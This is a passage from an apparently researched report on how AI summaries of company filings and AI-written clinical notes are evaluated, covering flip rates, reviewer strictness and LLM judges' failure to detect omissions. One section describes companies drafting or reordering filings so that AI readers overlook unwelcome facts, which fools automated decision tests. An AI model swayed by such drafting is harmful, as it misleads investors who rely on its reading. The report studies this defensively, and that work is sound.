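The study's most important limit is that no investor took part. At some firms, one AI program summarises filings and another acts on the summary, so the relevant reader is a model. But Cooley reports that only 10% of the institutional investors surveyed gave AI a primary, directing role in decisions, while 60% said it informed decisions under human oversight.

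People and models can respond to the same text in opposite ways. In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) gave market reports to three experienced investors and three language models and had them pick stocks they expected to rise or fall. With end-of-day reports, all three models were most accurate when they read the journalists' version, while all three investors did better with AI-written reports on companies the journalists had mentioned. The models also traded more, averaging about 13 purchases after reading journalists' morning briefs, compared with fewer than three for the investors.

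Three people are too few to show how investors generally behave, and these reports drew on thousands of news articles rather than one filing. Still, the reversal suggests that a summary that leaves Gemini's decision unchanged could change a fund manager's.

There is better evidence that summaries affect human judgment at all. *Automatic summarization of earnings releases*, a 2019 experiment that predates modern chatbots, found that investors valued a company lower, and with more confidence, when its earnings release came with a computer-made summary instead of one by management. The choice of summary changed their valuations even though they also had the release itself, and the algorithm had copied whole sentences from it, so every claim in its summary had support.

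Summaries also affect what investors ask about. In a field experiment in *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025), companies whose investors received an AI summary of the annual report during a virtual call got 46% more questions than other companies. The extra questions came more from inexperienced investors and followed the topics in the summary more closely. The increased engagement is a benefit, but the results suggest that investors may not discuss topics the summary leaves out.

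In *Beyond Turing Test* (2024), amateurs and professionals read a neutral summary of an earnings call and made a decision. They then read an analysis of the same call by GPT-4, and some in both groups changed their decisions. The analysis was meant to persuade, so the study tests influence more than summarising.

How a summary is delivered can affect investors even when its content is identical. Croom (2025), in *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, had investors answer questions about two companies' earnings releases with a fictional ChatGPT-based tool. Some typed questions and watched the answers appear word by word, while others saw the same questions and answers as fixed text. Those who typed rated their own ability higher but did worse on a quiz about the information. In a later experiment with a harder task, the higher self-ratings made people more willing to invest. A test that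 compares only the wording of the source and the summary would miss this effect, which could affect many people. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024), in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, surveyed 2,175 small investors and found that about half already used generative AI for financial information or decisions.

None of these experiments measured a flip rate for people that could be compared with the 31.5% for models. A direct test would give one group of investors a filing and a similar group its summary. A third group would read the filing twice, to measure how often investors change their minds anyway.

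### When a flip is an improvement

If an investor decides differently after reading a summary instead of the full filing, the summary is at fault only if the decision based on the filing was better. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) point out in *Bloated Disclosures* that a reader with unlimited time and attention could always do at least as well with the original, because they could ignore the padding themselves. Real readers get tired and miss things in long filings, so a summary may lead them to a better decision.

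Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo summarise MD&A sections and earnings calls from 2009 to 2020. The summaries averaged about 25% as long as the MD&A sections and 30% as long as the calls. They also had a stronger tone than the originals, whether positive or negative, and that tone explained share-price movements around the disclosure better than the tone of the originals did. In one example, the summary of a Disney call from November 2022 dropped the chief executive's family trip to Disneyland and kept the losses in the direct-to-consumer business.

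The paper carries a notice that its authors are re-evaluating their data, methods and conclusions, so these results may not stand. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev suggest that the tone may get stronger because the summary removes empty hedging, while Lee and colleagues see a similar loss of qualifiers as damage. Both can be right, depending on the qualifier. An investor loses nothing if a summary drops "Results may vary", but could misread the growth figure if it drops "$40 million came from a one-time settlement".

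Three of the same researchers later worked on an experiment with people. *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, by LeCompte, reports that participants received either raw earnings-call transcripts or summaries by ChatGPT 4o. Compared with raw transcripts, summaries written for the reader's level of expertise improved forecasts of the next year's earnings by 18% for sophisticated participants and by 7% for the others. The registration, *AI, Investor Expertise, and Investment Decisions*, specifies random assignment, so it is unlikely that the summaries went mostly to people who were already better forecasters. If summaries improve forecasts, a standard that penalises every change in forecasts would also penalise the improvements.

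Lee and colleagues found something similar in a commercial forecasting product that institutional investors use. They measured how well its predicted ranking of companies by next-quarter return matched the actual ranking. Audited summaries improved this correlation by 8.3% over the full disclosures and by 23.8% over plain summaries, which implies that plain summaries lowered it by about 12.5% compared with the full text. The paper gives only relative changes, so the absolute gain could be small. For example, an 8.3% improvement would raise a correlation of 0.05 to only 0.054. If the gain is real, though, even a model that could read the full disclosure forecast better from an audited summary.

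It therefore makes sense to use the flip rate to pick out summaries for closer reading. The product in the case study does roughly this. It runs the audit on summaries that change the decision, and keeps the original disclosure if the discrepancy remains.

### The right decision for the wrong reasons

Checking decisions can't replace checking claims, because a summary can also be wrong and leave the decision unchanged. Suppose a summary of the invented filing reported that one customer provided 83% of revenue, swapping the digits of 38%. An investor who was already pessimistic because of that customer would stay pessimistic, so the error would not raise the flip rate. Two errors that push the investor in opposite directions can also cancel out.

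The result also depends on whose decision the test uses. The study's question was about returns over one quarter, so a summary that passes could still leave out what a supplier needs to judge whether the company will pay its bills next month.

The flip rate depends on how finely the test divides the options, even for one reader, so it means little without a list of those options. When the researchers replaced the three options with five, Gemini's flip rate with plain summaries rose from 33.0% to 36.0% on report sections and from 23.9% to 30.7% on calls.

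TVD handles part of this problem. If an option's payoff depends only on the outcomes in the test, then the summary can change its expected payoff by at most

TVD × (best payoff − worst payoff)

Plain summaries of report sections have an average total variation distance (TVD) of 0.153. At that TVD, reading the summary instead of the source changes the expected value of a bet that could gain or lose $100 by at most about $31. A low TVD therefore limits this error for investors with different stakes in the same question, but not for the supplier, whose question wasn't tested.

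The test in US securities law is whether information would matter to a reasonable investor, so it isn't tied to a particular decision. It covers more readers but doesn't produce a number. A developer could get some of that breadth and still have numbers by testing each summary against several decisions, such as whether to buy shares in the company, lend to it or supply it, and reporting the flip rate (how often the summary changes the decision) for each.

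### Filings written for AI readers

Companies write their own filings and have reasons to influence how investors read them, so a filing may not be the fixed and honest standard this report has so far assumed. Some AI models give less attention to material in the middle of a long document, and a company can exploit this known weakness by drafting its filings so that models overlook unwelcome facts. Bloomberg Government quotes Bradford Levy, a University of Chicago professor who teaches this as a class exercise. Some students move a disclosure's paragraphs around without rewriting them, and others then try to undo the bias.

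The article names no company that does this and doesn't estimate how many do. Other sources show only that the conditions for it exist. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention When AI Writes for AI* cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 60% of investor-relations staff already used AI in their work, though that isn't evidence of bad intent. Axios' *How institutional investors are using AI in investment research* (2026) predicts that communications teams will start writing messages that chatbots can easily repeat. Those messages could be clearer, or they could be slogans that are more likely than the caveats to appear in a summary.

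A company can defeat the decision test by burying bad news in a long filing, because the test takes the model's reading of the full source as correct. Suppose the invented filing ran to 80 pages, with the sentence about the customer on page 41. A decision model that reads the whole filing might miss that sentence and decide "neutral". Summary D, which also omits the customer, would lead to "neutral" too and get full marks. A better summary that mentions the customer would lead to "bear" and count as a flip, so the test would favor the summary that the company's executives would prefer.

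One defence is to borrow Levy's exercise and have the decision model read the source several times with its sections in different orders. If the decision changes with the order, the source reading isn't a reliable standard, and a person should look at the filing. Moving paragraphs would be less likely to affect an auditing agent that searches for particular subjects, such as large customers or one-time gains. But the agent would need a list of subjects, and the main attraction of the decision test was that it didn't need one.

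Rearranging text at least leaves the facts in the filing. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, is considering requiring companies to disclose less about executive pay and risk factors, partly because filings are so long. Levy told Bloomberg Government that AI makes length less of a problem, and that the SEC should think more about how managers might bias filings that investors read through AI. If a shorter filing no longer mentioned the customer, investors would make the same decision whether they read the filing or a perfect summary of it, so comparing the two could not reveal the risk.

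## How the error rate of AI clinical notes depends on the standard

A reader who doubts a summary of a company filing can go back to the filing, but after a medical appointment the summary becomes the record. An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to check and sign. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such product, Suki, which fetches information about the patient from the health record, transcribes the conversation and uses language models to turn both into a structured note. The transcript is the source document here, but the next doctor to treat the patient will normally read only the note.

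Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who report on such summaries. Some AI systems are surely better than others, but counting errors differently can produce differences of that size from the same notes.

### A census of three scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C, on the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were mock British GP appointments between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the team wrote the other 40. The scribes produced 565 notes (Scribe A wrote two per consultation). None of the scribes had access to a patient record.

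The team then used language models to find errors:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, looking for one kind of error on each of eleven passes and for anything else on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated their importance, and the 5,898 that it rated medium or high went forward.
3. Two reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared each candidate with the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to refute it if they could defensibly do so.
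4. Where the two disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided.

Only 618 candidates survived, about one in ten. They came from 177 notes, 31.3% of the total. The share of notes is more reliable than the number of findings, because several passes could report the same mistake. The team estimates that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. The count also misses some real errors, because the passes may not have proposed them all and nobody audited the 7,780 candidates that the importance filter removed.

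### What the scribes got wrong

Wrong details made up 33.5% of the upheld findings, additions 29.3%, omissions 23.1% and misplaced text 7.4%. The rest didn't fit a category.

The largest cluster, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. One clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another 93 findings involved an invented name or sex. In one case the patient's name was inaudible, and the note recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

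Scribes B and C also recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. These account for 42 findings from ten consultations, or about 13 distinct errors. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. Scribe C's note still included a physical-examination section describing the rash. The next doctor to read it would assume a colleague had seen the rash.

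A claim check could easily miss one rarer error. A clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead, and the note recorded the thumb splint as applied. A checker that stopped at the transcript's first mention of the splint would find apparent support for the note.

In ordinary use, many scribes would get the patient's name and sex from the health record. Fox and colleagues therefore recalculated the rate without the invented identities and without 44 findings in which a scribe had turned a word such as "yesterday" into a calendar date. That left 140 notes with an upheld error, or 24.8%. The rate for scribes connected to a health record could be higher or lower, because the record might not prevent all of the excluded errors and might prevent others.

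### The same candidates under four standards

The team next measured how much the result depended on the reviewers, using a sample of 115 notes. These notes contained 1,295 candidate errors, and the team already had each reviewer's separate verdict on every one. It then had Claude Opus 5 judge the same candidates again, with the same evidence and settings but a more lenient instruction.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
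|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both reviewers with tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The first and last rows differ only in the instruction, which changed the verdict on 902 candidates, all from refuted to upheld. The first two rows differ only in the model, and the share of notes with an error doubles. Adding a second reviewer and a tiebreak to Claude Opus 5 made almost no difference. If GPT-5.5 had been the only reviewer of the census, the paper might well have reported errors in one note in two.

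Between 28% and 97% of the same notes contain an error, depending on the standard. The number of upheld findings per note varies even more, from about 1.1 to 8.9, because a note with nine errors counts only once in the percentage.

The standard also affected how the products compared. Under the strict panel, the highest share of upheld candidates for any product was 4.5 times the lowest. Under the lenient instruction, the ratio fell to 1.2, and Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking. A buyer can't assume that a standard that is too harsh or too lenient will still rank the products correctly.

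The experiment covers only the review stage. Different discovery passes would have proposed other candidates, and the panel ran only once, so nobody knows how much its verdicts vary between runs.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Under the strict instruction, the reviewer had to "be a hard skeptic" about the alleged error and reject it if it was clinically immaterial, or if it was a paraphrase, a normal documentation convention or a justified clinical inference. The reviewer also had to reject it when uncertain. Under the lenient instruction, an error counted if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

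"Strict" here means that anyone alleging an error needs strong evidence, so the AI scribe gets the benefit of the doubt. In *Averaging Bias*, the strict judge must instead fail a summary's sentence when in doubt. Two companies could therefore both truthfully advertise a "strict review" while using opposite rules for doubtful cases.

The strict panel upheld 4.3% of the candidate errors involving text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. A reviewer who only has to find a defence for a misplaced sentence can easily do so, but most people would still want the sentence moved.

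In a more worrying case, a note turned a general teaching point about meningitis into an observation that the patient had a non-blanching rash (one that doesn't fade under pressure). The patient's documented rash did fade. Both strict reviewers rejected this candidate error, but a clinician who later judged it without knowing their verdict called it a real error of critical severity.

The strict rule also changes the mix of errors. The panel upheld 32.2% of candidates about wrong doses and measurements but only 6.1% of those about omissions. A reviewer can settle a dose by looking at the transcript, whereas an omission requires a judgment about what the note needed. The panel also tended to reject an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, even in a section where a doctor wouldn't look for it. Fox and colleagues cite audits by human reviewers in which omissions made up 54%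 to 86% of all errors, compared with 23.1% in their own census. (Whether AI judges can detect omissions reliably at all is a separate problem.)

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) compared a strict standard with a looser one. They work for Augnito, which makes clinical documentation software. One AI judge had to flag anything in the notes from 100 consultations that the transcript didn't directly state, which gave an average hallucination rate of 35.2%. A second judge accepted paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences and could look terms up in a medical knowledge base. This gave a rate of 9.1%, close to the 10.4% from human annotators.

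Some of the first judge's objections were unreasonable. A patient said he took Zestril, and the judge flagged the note for listing lisinopril, which is the generic name of the same drug. The second judge accepted synonyms like this, but it also accepted a plan in the same note that the doctor had never mentioned, to consider referral to a stomach specialist if the symptoms persisted. The judge allowed the plan because medical guidelines recommend it, but a later reader would credit the doctor with a plan that the software had supplied. In Ding and colleagues' terms, the plan is at best Out-Dependent.

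The note also gave the patient "a 15 pack-year history" of smoking. He had said he smoked for about fifteen years, but not how much. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, so the figure is right only if he smoked a pack a day. Vachhani and colleagues don't mention this figure. Their second judge's average is close to the human annotators' average, but the averages don't show whether they flagged the same claims.

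### What the clinicians' checks showed

Two clinicians checked samples from the census without knowing which candidates the panel had upheld. One, a physician and co-author of the paper, accepted 20 of 21 upheld findings as genuine errors. The other, who had no other part in the study, accepted 12 of 12. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of upheld findings that are genuine are wide, at 77% to 99% for the physician's review and 76% to 100% for the other clinician's.

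The two clinicians also accepted all 13 candidates in the samples that the panel had rejected despite rating them highly important. The panel may have been too forgiving of the scribes. It is also possible that people tend to agree with an alleged error when they are shown one, which is hard to rule out because the clinicians rejected only one of 46 items. Including some deliberately false allegations in the samples would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

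An earlier check suggested the opposite. The physician author reviewed ten omissions the panel had refused to count, agreed with the panel on eight, and felt unable to judge the other two. But most of those items showed only part of the note.

Adding more clinicians might not settle which flagged errors are genuine. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

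Composo employees wrote the paper. Their company sells tools for evaluating AI, so it benefits from a finding that error rates depend heavily on the evaluator. They used none of Composo's commercial products in the study, and they released the prompts, the code and all 618 findings with the relevant transcript quotes. They withheld the scribes' names and the notes, so outsiders can rerun the method but can't check the figures for each product.

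### From 1.47% of sentences to a third of notes

The 1.47% at the bottom of the published range matches a result in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The researchers all worked for Tortus, which makes an AI scribe. They collected 450 notes over 18 experiments, mostly with different prompts for GPT-4. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers found unsupported content in 191 of 12,999 sentences.

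That looks about twenty times better than 31.3%, but it is a share of sentences. The notes averaged about 29 sentences each. If the errors were spread at random, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 ≈ 0.35

So the same data could have been reported as errors in one note in three. The true share would be lower if errors clustered in a few notes, and it can't be above 42%, because there were only 191 faulty sentences across 450 notes. Most of the transcripts came from the same collection of mock GP appointments that Fox's team used. In the Fox study, 43.4% of notes had an upheld error of some kind. The two studies still counted different things, but their results are much closer than they appear from the headlines.

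The omission rate has yet another denominator, the number of sentences in the transcripts. The doctors found that the notes had left out 1,712 of 49,590 sentences, or 3.45%. There were nine omitted sentences for every hallucinated one, or nearly four omissions per note, but comparing the two rates makes omissions seem only a little over twice as common. Dividing by the length of the conversation also means that the omission rate falls when a patient talks more, even if the number of omissions stays the same.

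Asgari and colleagues called an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. This is close to the same-decision standard, except that doctors judge whether a decision could change instead of observing whether it does. Of the 191 hallucinations, 84 were major. A company that counted only major hallucinations could truthfully report a rate of 0.65% of sentences.

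Only one of the earlier omission figures that Fox's team compares with its own is a share of notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians reviewed 356 AI drafts of their own notes and found an accidental omission in 18%. The census found one in 15.4% of notes. The reviewers and methods were so different that the two rates could be close by chance.

An error rate can help a developer choose between versions of a system even if its threshold is debatable, as long as the threshold stays the same. With one set of prompt changes, Tortus reduced major hallucinations from four to one in 25 notes. When it had the model break the transcript into separate facts before writing the note, there were 25 major hallucinations.

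### How often doctors' own notes fail

The census has no human-written notes for comparison, so it can't show whether scribes make more errors than the doctors they relieve.

Palm and colleagues, whose study came from Suki, compared AI notes with notes that specialists wrote from recordings of 97 real appointments. Reviewers who didn't know which notes were the AI's answered a yes-or-no question about whether each note contained hallucinated content. They found some in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The AI did worse, but a reader who saw only the 31% would not know that the same reviewers had faulted physicians' notes too. The 31% does not corroborate the census's 31.3%, because different reviewers answered a different question.

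The specialists worked from the recordings and had not been at the appointments. They therefore had nearly the same information as the software, which makes the comparison fair, but doctors don't normally write notes this way. A treating doctor can examine the patient and may properly record a swollen ankle that nobody mentioned aloud, which would count as an invention if the note were checked against the transcript. The doctor may also write the note hours later, having forgotten much of the visit. In the Tortus study, notes that clinicians wrote from transcripts had slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes but fewer omissions.

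Studies of overall quality conflict. According to HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026), a study in the US Veterans Health Administration found that notes by 18 humans scored higher than notes by 11 AI scribes on all five standard cases. UW Medicine (2026) reports that the scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Yet Palm's reviewers rated the AI notes more thorough and better organised than the physicians' notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial with only 18 pairs of notes, the AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes averaged 34.6.

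All three used versions of the same questionnaire, the PDQI-9, which may be part of the problem. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which pairs of raters used it to score 220 emergency-department notes, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.07. Suki's own researchers have since criticised the field's methods and concluded that even newer tools for assessing notes have low reliability, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality playbook*.

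### What a published error rate should state

NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions. As Fox and colleagues point out, the guidance doesn't give a standard for producing that rate, so a supplier could choose the method that makes its product look best. To interpret the number, a hospital would need to know:

- The unit: whether the rate is a share of notes, sentences or claims, or a number of errors per note. For omissions, this includes whether the supplier divided by the length of the note or of the transcript.
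- The review instruction, word for word, including who gets the benefit of the doubt and which inferences count as supported.
- The reviewer: which model and version, or what kind of clinician. Fox's team cites another vendor's preprint in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2% of the same notes.
- The severity threshold. One vendor's published figure of 90.2% for captured information treats a missing fact as a defect only if it is major or critical.
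- The human comparison: how notes by people scored under the same review, and whether those people had been at the appointment.

The census found that 31.3% of notes had at least one error that a model rated medium or high in importance and that was upheld by an AI panel instructed to reject doubtful allegations. It had no human-written notes for comparison. This description is long, but it makes clear that the figure is a share of notes, not of sentences.

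A hospital choosing between scribes could test the products on the same consultations under one published standard instead of relying on suppliers' figures. Running the error-finding and review steps on all 565 notes cost Fox's team about $530. The sample needs to be large, because with 115 notes the confidence interval ran from 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to separate two products whose true error rates are ten points apart.

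## Detecting what AI clinical notes leave out

The AI reviewers in the census of scribes rejected most of the alleged omissions. They may have been right, or AI judges may be bad at detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation in a companion to the census, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They gave AI judges notes with a known fact missing and counted how often the judges detected the omission.

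### Building notes with one fact missing

To score a judge, Fox and colleagues needed notes whose omissions they already knew. The usual shortcut is to treat a clinician's own note as the answer key and compare other notes with it. To check whether that was reliable, they first compared 98 clinicians' notes, from two public collections of mock appointments, with transcripts of the same appointments.

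All 98 notes had at least one discrepancy serious enough to affect how someone understood or managed the patient's condition. The British notes averaged 10.7 of these and the American notes 7.1. Missing facts were the most common kind. Some notes also presented a guess as a definite diagnosis, such as "i think you've got a little contusion".

The 100% figure probably makes the clinicians look worse than they were, because an AI auditor with strict instructions found the discrepancies and the British notes were meant to be terse. Still, an answer key that lacks several facts can't show whether an AI note has left out those same facts.

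So the team built its key from the transcripts:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three AI critics checked the list.
2. A model corrected the clinician's note until it agreed with the list. This became the clean note.
3. A model found every place where the clean note stated a chosen fact.
4. The team deleted that fact, either everywhere or only from its main place, and models from two different families checked the result.

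Each pair consists of a clean note and a copy missing one fact. The main test used 293 such pairs, along with 202 pairs in which the copy had an added or altered statement instead.

The first step seems to work well. The team wrote 27 consultations and listed the facts in each, and the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts. Deleting a fact was harder than listing it, because the clean notes stated about a third of their facts more than once. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, only 71 passed the final check. In the others, a trace of the fact usually survived, or the note no longer read naturally.

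### Near chance on omissions

The main measure is paired discrimination, which shows how often a judge gives the faulty note a lower score than its clean copy. A tie counts as half:

paired discrimination = (faulty note scored lower + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

A judge that guesses gets 0.5. One judge scored the faulty note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%. Ties count as half, so its result was 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585.

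Fox and colleagues built eight versions of a judge on one GPT model with its reasoning switched off. The versions differed in whether the judge checked only for unsupported statements or also for completeness, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether the team asked it once or eight times. Across the eight versions, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The table shows three of these versions and a Gemini model given one of the same prompts.

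| Judge | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| GPT, support and completeness, score, asked once | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| GPT, support and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, support and completeness, score, asked once | 0.961 | 0.683 |

Even these figures overstate how well the judges would do in a hospital, which has only the one note and no clean copy to compare it with. On single notes, the GPT judge in the third row flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could easily be chance. Two yes-or-no versions that checked completeness flagged more than 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean notes.

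Gemini did better here, flagging 19.9% of the notes with omissions and only 2.1% of the clean ones. Its reasoning can't be switched off completely, so the improvement could come from the model or from the extra reasoning. Either way, not every model fails on single notes, although Gemini was still far better at spotting additions than omissions.

Human reviewers may not share AI judges' particular difficulty with omissions. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions and about the same share of planted false statements. The task and texts were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people miss many errors of both kinds.

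### Nothing to point at

When a note leaves out an allergy, the judge has no phrase to compare with the transcript, as it would if the note gave the wrong dose.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness outside medicine in *AbsenceBench*. They gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing, a task that a short program could solve perfectly. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code.

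The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% on a score that combines the share of missing lines a model found with the share of its answers that were right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6%. But when the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems instead of deleting lines, all three models they tested scored around 99.5%. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for anyone checking a summary with a single important gap.

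Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text. Attention compares what the model is looking for with a "key" attached to each piece of the text. A deleted line has no key, so attention has nothing to match. To test this, they inserted a marker wherever a line had been deleted. Scores rose by 35.7% on average across three models and two kinds of marker.

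This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A marker also shows the model where the gaps are and how many to look for, which would help a human reader too. Markers wouldn't solve the problem in clinical notes, since anyone who could place one correctly would already have found the omission.

Newer models may well have mastered the poems, but the imbalance remains. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed answer keys meant to list every acceptable answer to a question. Small models caught wrongly inserted answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. They suggested about one wrong addition for each key that was already complete, but when two answers were missing, they recovered them only 10–15% of the time. A frontier model looked more balanced, catching insertions only about 1.5 times as often as missing answers, but its success rate with missing answers was no better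 than its false alarm rate.

### A judge told to ignore omissions

Some AI judges are not instructed to look for omissions. Composo, the company that employs Fox's team, uses one such judge in its own evaluation work. The prompt calls the judge a "clinical safety reviewer" and instructs it to flag notes with factual errors, but also includes the sentence "Omissions are NOT errors."

The rule fits the common practice of scoring omissions separately from false claims. But hospital staff who are told that a safety reviewer passed a note might reasonably assume that someone checked it for missing allergies.

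Fox and colleagues tried three wordings of the prompt: the original, one without the exclusion, and one that replaced the exclusion with an instruction to flag clinically significant omissions.

| Wording | Paired discrimination on omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.518 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Exclusion removed | 0.505 | 13.1% | 12.1% |
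| Told to flag omissions | 0.556 | 25.6% | 12.1% |

Removing the exclusion didn't help, but adding the positive instruction helped the judge catch more omissions without extra false alarms, so it is worth including in any judge meant to detect them. Even with that instruction, the judge missed about three-quarters of omissions, and its score of 0.556 is much closer to chance than to the 0.886 the original judge reached on added or altered content.

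The team also used an optimiser, GEPA, to rewrite the prompts. GEPA runs a prompt on examples, has a second model propose a new version based on the mistakes, and keeps the versions that score better. One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on 47 new ones. A vendor that reported only the first result would be presenting chance variation as an improvement.

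### Listing the facts first

What did help was to stop asking whether anything was missing. The team's pipeline asks a series of smaller questions instead:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. There are about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the importance of the rest. "Critical" means that getting the fact wrong could change the patient's care or put them at risk.
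3. A judge decides whether each fact is in the note, and a further check re-examines the ones it calls absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

Replacing "Is anything missing?" with "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" gives the judge something definite to search for. A reduced version with only the listing and checking steps reached a paired discrimination of 0.786 on omissions in a held-out set of pairs. The best of the eight ordinary judges ranged from 0.53 to 0.65 on the same pairs.

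Most of the benefit came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. When the team gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for a single score, its paired discrimination rose only from 0.570 to 0.634. Letting the judge reason at length without the list gave 0.670, and combining the two gave 0.699.

Detection also depends on how the pipeline uses those verdicts. One option is to compute each note's coverage of the listed facts and flag notes below a cut-off. With the cut-off set to flag 2.1% of clean notes, this caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission. The rule about critical facts used the same verdicts and caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate. Coverage did worse because one missing fact in 38 barely changes a note's score. Clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. Coverage may be a fair way to compare two summarising systems over hundreds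 of documents, but it is a poor way to detect an omission in a single summary.

The other successful method used a prompt that the optimiser had written in an early run. The prompt tells the judge to list the transcript's facts, check each one, and then give a score out of ten, all in a single call. It did badly at first because the judge couldn't work through the instructions with its reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the judge gave nearly every clean note exactly 10, so the team could treat any lower score as a flag. The results below use the majority verdict of three runs.

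| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

The single prompt catches more omissions and costs much less, but more of its flags are wrong. If 15% of notes have an omission, roughly the rate in the census, then among 1,000 notes the pipeline would correctly flag about 37 and wrongly flag 23, so 62% of its flags would be right. The single prompt would correctly flag about 55 and wrongly flag 53, so 51% would be right. Its flags also take longer to check. A doctor can check in seconds whether a note mentions an allergy, but checking a score of 9 means rereading the whole note against the transcript.

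Neither method can simply be adjusted to match the other's detection and false-alarm rates. When the team widened the pipeline's rule to include facts of medium importance, the pipeline caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the clean ones, because good notes often leave out minor facts.

### What both methods still miss

The pipeline missed three-quarters of the notes with an omission, and the single prompt missed almost two-thirds. Both did worst when a note had lost the main statement of a fact but repeated the fact elsewhere. In one such note, the examination section had lost an important finding that the doctor's impression further down still relied on. Of the 57 notes of this kind, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four.

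Some of these notes arguably aren't faulty, since someone who reads the whole note would find the fact. But in 55 of the 61 cases the team built, the surviving mention was under a different heading, and a hurried doctor who reads only the examination section would miss it. Checking each section separately might catch these cases, but the team hasn't tried it.

The pipeline is also poor at detecting added or altered content. Its coverage score reached only 0.661 on such content, well below any of the ordinary judges, because inventing a symptom doesn't remove any fact from the list. A hospital using the pipeline would also need an ordinary claim check. The single prompt doesn't have this problem, scoring 0.978 on the same content.

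The rates in the table also don't carry over to real products. The team ran both methods on 261 notes from the census, 87 with a verified omission and 174 in which the census had found no errors. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the first group and 22.4% of the second. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Real notes lack many facts rather than one, so both methods flag them more often. Some of the flagged notes in the second group may have real omissions that the census missed, but a hospital can't run a system that flags nearly half of its apparently sound notes. With a lower cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32.2% and 5.2%, which is usable, but every buyer would have to find that cut-off on its own notes.

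The pipeline flagged 45 notes that had a verified omission. In 34 of them, the flag appeared to identify the same fact as the census, judging by the overlap in wording.

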